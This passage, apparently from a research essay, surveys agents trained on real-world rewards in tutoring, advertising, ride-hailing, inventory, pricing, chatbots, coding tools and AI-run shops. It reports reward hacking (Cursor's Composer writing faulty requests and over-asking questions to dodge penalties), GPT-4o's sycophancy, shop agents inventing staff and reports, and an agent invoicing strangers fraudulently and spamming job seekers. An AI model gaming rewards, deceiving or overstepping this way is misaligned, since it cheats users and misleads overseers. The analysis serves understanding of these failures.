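The agent mainly learned to achieve the same test gains with fewer activities, as the average fell from about ten to about four during training. Its learners gained more than those who followed an instructional designer's fixed order through all twelve activities. They gained about as much as learners who chose their own path, but fewer of them dropped out. The two comparison groups were small, with 91 and 66 people.

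The same approach did less well with children. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to choose between hints, encouragement, guiding questions and a smiley while children learned about volume. The reward was the improvement on an eight-question test, with a small penalty for hints, a small bonus when a child marked a reply as helpful, and a penalty of 8 for quitting. After more than 250 children, the policy still hadn't settled. Overall, children who used the tutor didn't improve significantly more than a control group without a story or adaptive help. Those with the lowest initial scores benefited most, in this study and in a follow-up with 35 children.

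Both rewards count improvements on individual questions but ignore questions that a learner got right at first and wrong later, so someone who guesses every time can appear to have learned something.

Quicker feedback and far more students make the data problem manageable. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) trained a system to choose which hint or explanation to show after a wrong answer in online science courses. The researchers needed only a few later answers to evaluate each choice, and they had hundreds of examples for individual hints. In a live test over 166,000 practice sessions, the learned choices produced significantly better results than random ones.

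The hint that most helped students on their second try wasn't always the one that most helped them on later questions. Schmucker and colleagues therefore let the system choose which outcome to train on for each question. Giving different students different hints seemed unlikely to improve results much further.

### Tutors trained on simulated students

Chatbot tutors can give many more replies than a system that picks from a few hints, so their developers often replace the student with a model. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes a tutor built on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers collected several candidate replies for each tutor turn in a conversation. One model predicted whether the student would answer correctly after each reply, and GPT-4o judged how well the reply followed good teaching practice. The researchers trained the tutor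 to prefer the replies that scored better. This raised the predicted chance of a correct answer, but no live students took part in the training.

The quality of the simulated student affects the quality of the tutor. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a chess tutor using a student simulator fitted to how people play, and compared it with a tutor whose reward came from GPT-5.4 playing the student. People rated the first tutor higher for accuracy, guidance and personalisation. In the second tutor's responses, 28% contained a misleading factual error. People were rating the tutors' explanations, so the ratings don't establish that anyone's chess improved.

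Adak and colleagues found the same gap across 88 studies of language-model tutors. Of these, 77 assessed teaching quality, but only 34 measured a later result, such as learning or success at a task.

### What exam marks miss

A tutor rewarded for solved exercises can take a shortcut by giving away the solution. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trained a tutor on conversations with a simulated student, balancing the student's success against a separate reward for good teaching. According to Adak and colleagues, putting more weight on immediate success made this tutor give away more solutions, while stricter teaching rules meant that the student solved fewer problems. An exam guards against this shortcut if students take it without the tutor.

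Using exam results as a reward can still encourage narrow teaching. Bassen and colleagues used the same six questions before and after their course, so their agent had no incentive to assign activities on material those questions left out. The Taipei exam gave 47 of its 100 marks for true-or-false questions and predicting what short programs would print, and the other 53 for writing programs by hand. An agent trained on those marks might drill students in reading code and neglect debugging, which the practice problems covered but the exam didn't test separately. The algorithm used in the Taipei trial never received the exam results, so it couldn't adapt to the exam in this way, which made the exam a better test.

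Exams also tend to come too soon to measure what students remember long term. In Taipei, students took the exam within two weeks of the last module. A tutor that has a pupil cram vocabulary the night before a Spanish exam could earn as much reward as one whose pupil still speaks the language a year later. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* acknowledges that a delayed test on new problems would measure learning better than its own reward does. Testing students again after six months would remove the incentive to cram, but it would also delay the agent's reward even further, and some students wouldn't come back.

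## Field trials with clicks, sales and income

An advert on Facebook can collect thousands of views and clicks in a day, so advertising companies have far more outcomes to learn from than schools do. But clicks are only a proxy for sales, which are themselves an imperfect measure of profit.

### How Meta trained a model on clicks

Meta, which owns Facebook, offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a language model that they trained for this tool in three steps:

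1. Advertisers often try several texts with the same image, title and target audience. The researchers collected texts that people had written and that had at least 2,000 views each. They formed about seven million pairs that differed only in the text, and marked the one with the higher click rate as the winner.
2. They trained a reward model to predict the winner of each pair.
3. The language model wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring texts more likely.

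The reward model gives each text $y$, written for a prompt $x$, a score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that the first text wins:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2))}}$$

A lead of 0.2, for example, means a probability of 55%.

The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it hadn't seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. Luck decides many of these pairs, which limits how accurate any model could be. If two texts have true click rates of 3% and 3.15% and each gets 2,000 views, the better text will have the higher measured rate only about 61% of the time, so even a perfect judge couldn't beat 61% on such pairs. Using millions of pairs averages out luck but not bias. Meta's software tests the texts and favours those that do well, so some may have won because they reached people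 who click more often.

In the third step, the researchers maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot|x),\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) - \alpha\,\text{length}(y)\,\big]$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the language model in training. The KL term (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far its choice of words has drifted from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the same model before this training. Drift is risky because the reward model learned from ordinary adverts and may be wrong about strange ones. The last term counts tokens, because the model tended to write texts that were too long. If $\alpha$ were 0.005, 40 extra tokens would cost 0.2 points, so they would be worth adding only if they raised the score by more than that.

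The penalties didn't fully prevent reward hacking. After a certain number of training steps, the texts became irrelevant or repetitive even though their scores kept rising. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a small number of human ratings and a second reward model, fitted to different data, to choose a version from partway through training. AdLlama's rewards were predictions based on clicks on other people's adverts, never clicks on its own texts.

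### What the Facebook trial measured

The trial ran for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected adverts. Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.0296), with about 3.3% of views leading to a click instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13%. Simply dividing each group's total clicks by its total views gives rates of 3.44% and 3.04%, a rise of 13%. AdLlama probably increased clicks, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

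These advertisers also created 18.5% more variations of their texts, but they did not create more adverts. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also make the click result harder to interpret, because Meta's software shows the variations that perform best. With more to choose from, it would probably find a better one even if AdLlama's wording were no better on average.

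The trial didn't measure purchases, advertisers' profits or whether the texts were true. Jiang and colleagues call the extra clicks a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but that return depends on what the clicks cost and what the visitors bought. They acknowledge that purchases are the real goal, but they used clicks because the purchase rate is far noisier.

AdLlama's reward doesn't check for false claims, and Jiang and colleagues discuss limitations such as creativity and variety, but not truthfulness. Advertisers have to select each text before it runs, which offers some protection. But in *Moloch's Bargain*, models trained to win over simulated customers sometimes invented product details, so truthfulness would have been worth measuring in AdLlama's ads.

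### Rewarding predicted sales

In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a reward that is closer to a sale. Their model writes adverts for the Chinese search engine Baidu. The main reward is the predicted share of views that lead to both a click and a *conversion*, the action an advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up. Other rewards encourage relevant, correct and varied adverts and discourage exaggerated or misleading claims. Penalties for risky words and overused phrases apply only to the words responsible, while the other rewards apply to the whole text.

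In a live test, the model trained with reinforcement learning had a conversion rate 9.19% higher than an older model's. For a model that had only learned to imitate successful adverts, the gain was 5.25%. If the two figures are comparable, the conversion rate was about 3.7% higher with reinforcement learning than with imitation alone. Wang and colleagues call their result statistically significant but don't report the test's size, its length or a margin of error. The evidence is therefore weaker than AdLlama's, although conversions are closer than clicks to what advertisers want.

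A separate experiment shows what happened when they added rewards to the training:

| Rewards | Predicted conversion rate | Variety | Correctness, relevance and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| The same, plus predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| All rewards (RELATE) | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Rewarding the model for predicted conversions more than tripled them, but its texts became more repetitive and scored worse on correctness and relevance. The other rewards fixed these problems but cut predicted conversions by more than half. Some of the lost conversions might never have happened in practice, because a model that repeats a few high-scoring phrases may be exploiting errors in the reward model.

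### Taxis, stock, hotel rooms and bids

Some companies have let trained agents make decisions that affect income more directly. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the ride-hailing company DiDi matches drivers to passengers. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba orders stock for the products it sells itself on Tmall. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* covers both, along with trials by the hotel chain China Lodging Group and by Meta, whose software bids for advertising space on advertisers' behalf.

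| Company and task | Reward | Comparison | Result | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiDi: matching drivers to passengers | Fares, averaged by area | A method that ignores later rides, alternating every three hours for two weeks | Driver income up 1.3% | Full use in one large city from December 2021 |
| Alibaba: ordering stock | Fewer days sold out, less time in storage | A simulation of the old system for April 2025 | Stock held for one day less (imported products) or two days less (domestic ones) | Full use by October 2025 |
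| China Lodging Group: room discounts | Room payments, net of cancellations | A weighted mix of other hotels, March to June 2015 | Revenue per available room up 11.8% | The chain adopted the system |
| Meta: bidding | Value of the advertising space won | The old bidding rule, in two one-week tests | Performance up 0.17% and 0.16% | In production |

DiDi's agent estimates how much a driver in each area can expect to earn during the rest of the day. Suppose a driver can take a £12 ride to a quiet suburb, where drivers earn another £40 on average, or an £8 ride to the station, where they earn another £58. In simplified form, the agent values the rides at £52 and £66, so it prefers the ride to the station. A conventional matching program combines these values with factors such as the distance to the passenger and assigns drivers every two seconds.

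The 1.3% gain is an average over five cities, weighted by the number of requests, and two of the cities accounted for 86% of requests. A simple average of the five results is only 0.6%, and in one of the smaller cities driver income fell by 0.7%. The results table gives no margins of error. However, the trial may have understated the benefit, because when the old method took over after three hours, drivers were still where the agent had sent them, which probably raised the old method's results.

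Alibaba's agent tries to minimise roughly $S + T/2$, where $S$ is the percentage of days on which a product sells out and $T$ is the average number of days that stock stays in the warehouse. A honey shop that sells out on 5% of days and stores its jars for an average of 30 days would score 20. Cutting the storage time to 24 days would lower the score to 19, even if the shop then sold out on 7% of days.

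The amount of honey a retailer orders hardly affects how many people want it. Xie and colleagues could therefore replay recorded demand to calculate how any other ordering policy would have done, although they had to estimate demand on days when a product sold out. Pricing policies can't be tested this way because prices affect demand.

The researchers also built a standard idea from inventory theory into the agent. Its network mainly sets a target stock level based on past and predicted demand, and the agent orders enough to reach that level. In tests on recorded data, removing this structure but keeping the same learning method raised the share of sold-out days by ten percentage points and increased the time stock was held by six days.

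In an earlier pilot, storage time fell by 9.5 days, a much better result than in the full rollout. But Alibaba had chosen products with obvious problems for the pilot, and such products often improve anyway. The full rollout's result is more realistic, although it comes from a comparison with a simulation of what the old system would have done.

The hotel chain's agent learned more directly from money than the other three, because it updated its policy using the actual payments that followed its own choices. At each of ten stages before a given night, it chose an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30%. Conventional software then divided the rooms among booking channels. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the trial covered only five hotels and measured revenue rather than profit, so it didn't count the cost of cleaning more rooms.

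Meta's bidding agent tuned only about two dozen numbers in an existing rule. To collect training data, Meta randomly varied bids by about 5% on a fraction of its traffic for two weeks, which reduced performance there by about half a percent. The later gain was a smaller percentage than this loss, but it applied to far more bids. Each test covered about 50 billion views, enough to distinguish a gain of 0.17% from chance.

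### Why profit is rarely the reward

None of these agents had profit as its reward. One reason is that profit arrives late. The hotel agent may set a discount up to 90 days before the guest's stay. DiDi's system couldn't get the result of each match back quickly enough, so it updates its estimates before the ride takes place, using a predicted probability $p$ that the ride will go ahead:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[\,p\,(r + \gamma V(s')) + (1-p)\,\gamma V(s) - V(s)\,\big]$$

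Here $V(s)$ is the value of the driver's current area, $s'$ is the destination, and $r$ is a smoothed fare. DiDi averages the trip's fare with earlier fares from the same area so that temporary discounts don't distort the estimates.

Profit also depends on accounting choices. Xie and colleagues avoided a reward in money because it is hard to estimate the cost of a lost sale or an unsold item. A shop cannot count the customers who left because the shelf was empty. Alibaba estimates that the new system reduced its stock by 350 million yuan and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital, which implies a cost of capital of about 3.8% a year. At 8%, the same reduction would save 28 million yuan a year, and an agent rewarded for profit would learn to hold less stock.

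Competition can also shrink a gain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes an agent that bid for search adverts on Alibaba. It raised purchases per yuan spent by 35% for ten advertisers with separate keywords, but by only 6.3% for a thousand advertisers competing with one another. The second gain rose to 13% when each agent's reward also included the purchases of all the other advertisers. The two groups contained different advertisers, so competition may not explain the whole drop. Competition could also shrink AdLlama's gain, since some of the clicks its users gained may have come from other advertisers.

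A company's profit doesn't measure harm to other people. Even total driver income can rise while some drivers earn less or passengers pay more. The conflict between profit and customers' interests is clearest when an agent sets prices, because it can raise profit by charging customers more for the same product.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Competition normally limits such price rises, but pricing agents may learn to avoid competing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning agents set prices against each other in a simulated market. The agents learned to charge more than competing firms normally would, even though nobody told them to cooperate and they couldn't communicate. If one agent undercut the other, both charged less for a while and then gradually returned to the high price.

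Simple arithmetic shows why this can pay. Suppose two honey shops each earn £40 a day at a high price. A shop that undercuts the other earns £60 for one day, but the price war that follows leaves it with £25 a day. Keeping the high price is better if

$$\frac{40}{1-\gamma} > 60 + \frac{25\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{that is, if } \gamma > 0.57$$

An agent will undercut its rival if it cares mostly about immediate profit, but not if it plans ahead. The long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want from agents therefore also makes high prices easier to sustain. A price war might last only a week or never end, and its length would change how much an agent must value future profit to keep prices high, but planning ahead would still help sustain them.

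Economists disagree about how far the result applies to real markets. The simulated agents needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. If an agent set one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years, and costs, customers and rivals would change during that time. Companies could train their agents in simulation first, but the agents would then compete against rivals they hadn't trained with.

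The result also depends on how the agents learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) studied agents that gave no weight to future profits. Prices could end up close to the monopoly level if the agents learned only from the prices they had charged, but competition brought prices down if they also calculated what other prices would have earned. Agents that ignore the future can't be deterred by the threat of a price war, so the high prices came from poor learning rather than anything like an agreement. Better algorithms would fix high prices caused by poor learning, but not those sustained by something like an agreement.

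The best-known field evidence on pricing software comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) treated abrupt changes in how stations set prices as signs that they had started using such software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both seemed to have adopted it, but not if only one had. This is what one would expect if the software weakened competition. The researchers couldn't examine the software, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned to keep prices high, whether its designers had programmed it to match rivals' prices, or whether it used reinforcement learning at all.

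*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that competition authorities have taken the simulated result seriously. The models in Vending-Bench formed their cartels by email, which leaves evidence of an agreement. Two agents that separately learn to avoid a price war may leave no such evidence.

In an ordinary field trial, researchers usually use the pricing software for some products or shops and compare their income with that of others. They could easily miss weaker competition this way, or even count it as a success. To find out whether pricing agents weaken competition, they would have to assign the agents to all the competing shops in some towns and none in others, then compare what customers pay.

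## Deployed systems that learn from users or run real shops

The hotel chain's agent kept adjusting its policy while guests were paying for rooms. Some AI companies similarly update language models using users' reactions. Others have put language models in charge of real shops and told them to make a profit. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which report their mistakes openly but often leave out sample sizes and margins of error.

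### ChatGPT's flattering update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, including better use of the model's memory of past chats, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

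For example, suppose the honey seller tells ChatGPT that she wants to put all her savings into a second shop. The main reward gives 0.8 to a reply that points out the risks and 0.6 to one that calls the plan brilliant, while users' thumb ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumb ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each raise the share of thumb ratings by 20 percentage points would therefore pass separate tests but together favor the flattering reply.

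OpenAI hasn't published a test that removes only the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed to the problem. But the explanation fits the simulations by Williams and colleagues, where training on thumbs alone taught chatbots to tell users what they wanted to hear.

Before the update's release, automatic tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small random group of users the new version, people seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance, because the A/B test also counted thumbs ratings, and a model that has learned to collect thumbs-ups will do well on that measure. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update.

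OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality even when A/B tests look good, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to let volunteers try some versions early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise in either statement to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure of good advice, but it arrives later, and many other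 things in a user's life affect it.

Silver and Sutton expect people's complaints to correct a bad reward. This happened to some extent, since user feedback helped reveal the problem within days, but the thumbs ratings in the reward were user feedback too. A thumbs-up is a measured consequence if the aim is to please the reader, but it is closer to a prejudgement if the aim is good advice, because the honey seller clicks the button before she has opened the second shop.

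### Training on accepted code

Tab, a feature of the AI code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model behind Tab on these choices. Unlike Meta's AdLlama, Tab learns from real reactions to its own suggestions.

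Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The expected reward is 0.15 at a 40% chance and −0.15 at a 10% chance. A designer wanting a 50% threshold would instead use rewards of 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

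Cursor's training method needs users' reactions to suggestions from the current policy. Each update makes the existing reactions out of date, so Cursor releases the new version to users and collects their reactions to it. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, so Cursor can complete as many cycles in half a day as GPT-5's automated laboratory did in six months. Cursor handles more than 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million per cycle, although the model doesn't show a suggestion for every request.

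The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. On these figures, Tab became less of a nuisance but not much more helpful. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they compared the two models.

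### Two ways to avoid a bad mark

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor had extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands on request. Like most coding agents, Composer had trained mainly on simulated tasks. These reproduce the computer well, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. Cursor therefore turned real users' responses into rewards, and could release a new version every five hours after checking it on standard tests.

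In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the post doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error.

Composer also found two ways to hack its reward. One involved the requests it writes to read a file or run a command, which must be in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any example with a faulty request, so Composer learned to write one when it was likely to fail at a task. If success earns 1 and failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting faulty requests as failures.

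Composer also exploited the reward by asking questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, so it began asking users to clarify their requests whenever an edit looked risky. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't limit how often Composer could do it, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

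In both cases, the agent found an option with no penalty and used it to avoid difficult work. Tab's reward includes such an option by design, because making no suggestion earns 0 and is often the right choice. But a programmer who asks Composer for a change expects one.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also more likely to be caught, because people who are trying to get work done will object. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. But the reward may not capture this, and users gave the flattering version of GPT-4o good ratings. Monitoring exposed the clarifying questions, and it has also exposed reward hacking in simulated tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an exercise in which a later model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model instead found a leftover file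 and extracted part of the missing code's definition from it, which Cursor discovered with monitoring tools.

### Why acceptance misleads less than approval

Programmers usually know what they were about to type, so they can check a short suggestion almost at once. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open version of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Users have a reason to choose carefully, because they have to delete any bad code they accept. They have less reason to be careful with a thumbs-up, since giving one to a bad reply creates no extra work for them.

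A chatbot can also influence the person who rates it. When it praises the honey seller's plan, its reply may be the main evidence she has about whether the plan is good. Tab can't sway a programmer in this way, because it shows her only a few lines of code. Every suggestion Tab shows is also either accepted or rejected, while only some chatbot users click thumbs up or down, and they may not be typical.

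Acceptance is still a proxy for useful code, since a suggestion can look right and contain a security flaw that nobody notices for months. Checking whether an edit stays in the code is better, because it gives developers time to find some mistakes.

This advantage may shrink as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. However, a user who returns after several hours may rely on the agent's own summary, so the agent could reduce complaints as effectively by writing a reassuring summary as by writing better code.

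### Project Vend

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through the office's messaging system, while people filled the shelves. It was instructed to generate profits, and Anthropic judged it partly by the shop's net worth, but profit was not used as a training reward. Anthropic mentioned training a model on business decisions only as a future possibility.

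Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which were popular in the office, for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days. At one point, it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer.

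Anthropic reported on the next phase in December 2025, again under the title *Project Vend*. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had shops in San Francisco, New York and London. It had access to the cost of each item, and its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weekly losses largely stopped. Anthropic states that it still hadn't trained a model specifically to run a shop.

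Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole payment, while a discount costs it only part. Cash would have looked very successful if judged on discounts alone. Anthropic thinks the business may have improved despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

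### Pleasing customers before making money

Between the two phases, Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covered seven vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies. The deployments involved six language models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help. The agents often put pleasing customers first.

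In the most expensive example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold $50 of store credit for $1. One customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and persuaded the agent to let him pay out of the credit itself. During the same promotion, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent estimated that it had promised goods worth about $493,000 in return for $40. It cancelled the orders after asking Andon Labs for guidance, so most of this loss never occurred. A customer had asked the agent to include scores for trust and business in every message, and Andon Labs thought the agent gave far more weight to those scores than to profit.

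Nearly all the deception Andon Labs found served to please someone. One agent invented a pricing team of four named people when asked who made sure prices were fair. Another made up findings and a document link when asked for a safety inspection report that didn't exist. Andon Labs saw no agent refuse maintenance or shutdown.

Both companies suspect that training the models as helpful assistants caused much of this behaviour. That is plausible, because the agents were trained to satisfy users but only told to make a profit, and Andon Labs found that reminding them of the profit goal helped for a while. However, newer models in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulation refused refunds and lied to suppliers. The models, instructions and customers all varied, so nobody can tell from these cases why the agents behaved differently.

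### Bigger shops and smaller profits in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent also based on Claude. The founders told Good Morning America that they wanted to understand how AI models behave in situations they expect to become common (*This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, 2026).

Five months later, the shop had few customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes reports by SFGate and IEEE Spectrum, reports that Luna had $60,000 left of its initial $100,000. Sales were far below the cost of running the AI. Luna repeatedly mistook a fixed electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it.

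People also do more of the managing than the publicity suggests. Andon Labs' cofounder told Fortune (2026) that its shops and cafés have no human "decision-makers", but the clerk said, "It's almost like I'm running the store." When Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

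A different agent, Mona, runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm and has had similar problems. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

Online businesses avoid some of these physical problems but have done no better. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which Andon Labs published in December 2026, three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. As Faisal describes, the models had no human help, had to offer easy refunds, and weren't allowed to contact strangers to find customers. These are the results after 77 hours:

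| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130, $311 |

新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) describes fifteen real businesses that AI agents ran for 77 hours. None made a profit, and the winner sold nothing. GPT-6.2 Astra concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed to pessimism rather than data. The conclusion was correct for those 77 hours, because an idle business would have beaten all fifteen. But profit over 77 hours is too short-term a proxy, since new businesses usually spend money before they earn any. An agent trained on it might learn to avoid starting a business at all, much as Composer learned to avoid risky edits.

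The ranking may also be due to luck. One of Claude's businesses, which sold funeral programmes, caused half of Claude's total loss, and five businesses per model are too few to average out such cases.

Other models with fewer restrictions did more harm. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour test in which seven agents each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. One, based on Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Another collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, and the agents earned nothing. If a few people had paid and the developers had then used the model's income as its training reward, they would have rewarded the fraud.

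### Shops without a comparison group

No person managed any of these shops under the same conditions, so the shops' losses don't show that an AI manager is worse than a human one. A person might also have failed to make money from an office fridge near free drinks.

The improvement in Project Vend is hard to explain for a similar reason. The models, tools and instructions all changed, and Anthropic notes that its employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts. With several machines running at once, the company could have given Claudius a manager at only some of them, though differences between offices might still have hidden the manager's effect. To reduce that problem, it could have alternated weeks with and without the manager at each machine, as Luo and colleagues alternated days at their cooling plants, although customers who got a bargain one week would probably ask for it the next.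 Andon Labs has begun to open Pion, the platform on which it runs its businesses, to other people. If enough of them use it, researchers could randomly assign businesses to agents or human managers.

A comparison group isn't enough on its own. OpenAI compared the new GPT-4o with the old one before the release, but its measures didn't capture flattery. Open-ended use can expose problems that nobody had thought to measure. For example, Claudius was ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. It also let customers convince it that an Anthropic employee had been elected to run the company.

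Someone has to notice such problems before they can be fixed. Andon Labs had only seven vending machines, so it could read almost every conversation with a customer, and a person approved each purchase. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when an update made it flatter them, and the fault was obvious because it affected so many conversations. If the model had flattered only the most gullible 2% of users, as chatbots learned to do in simulations by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI might have taken much longer than a weekend to find out.
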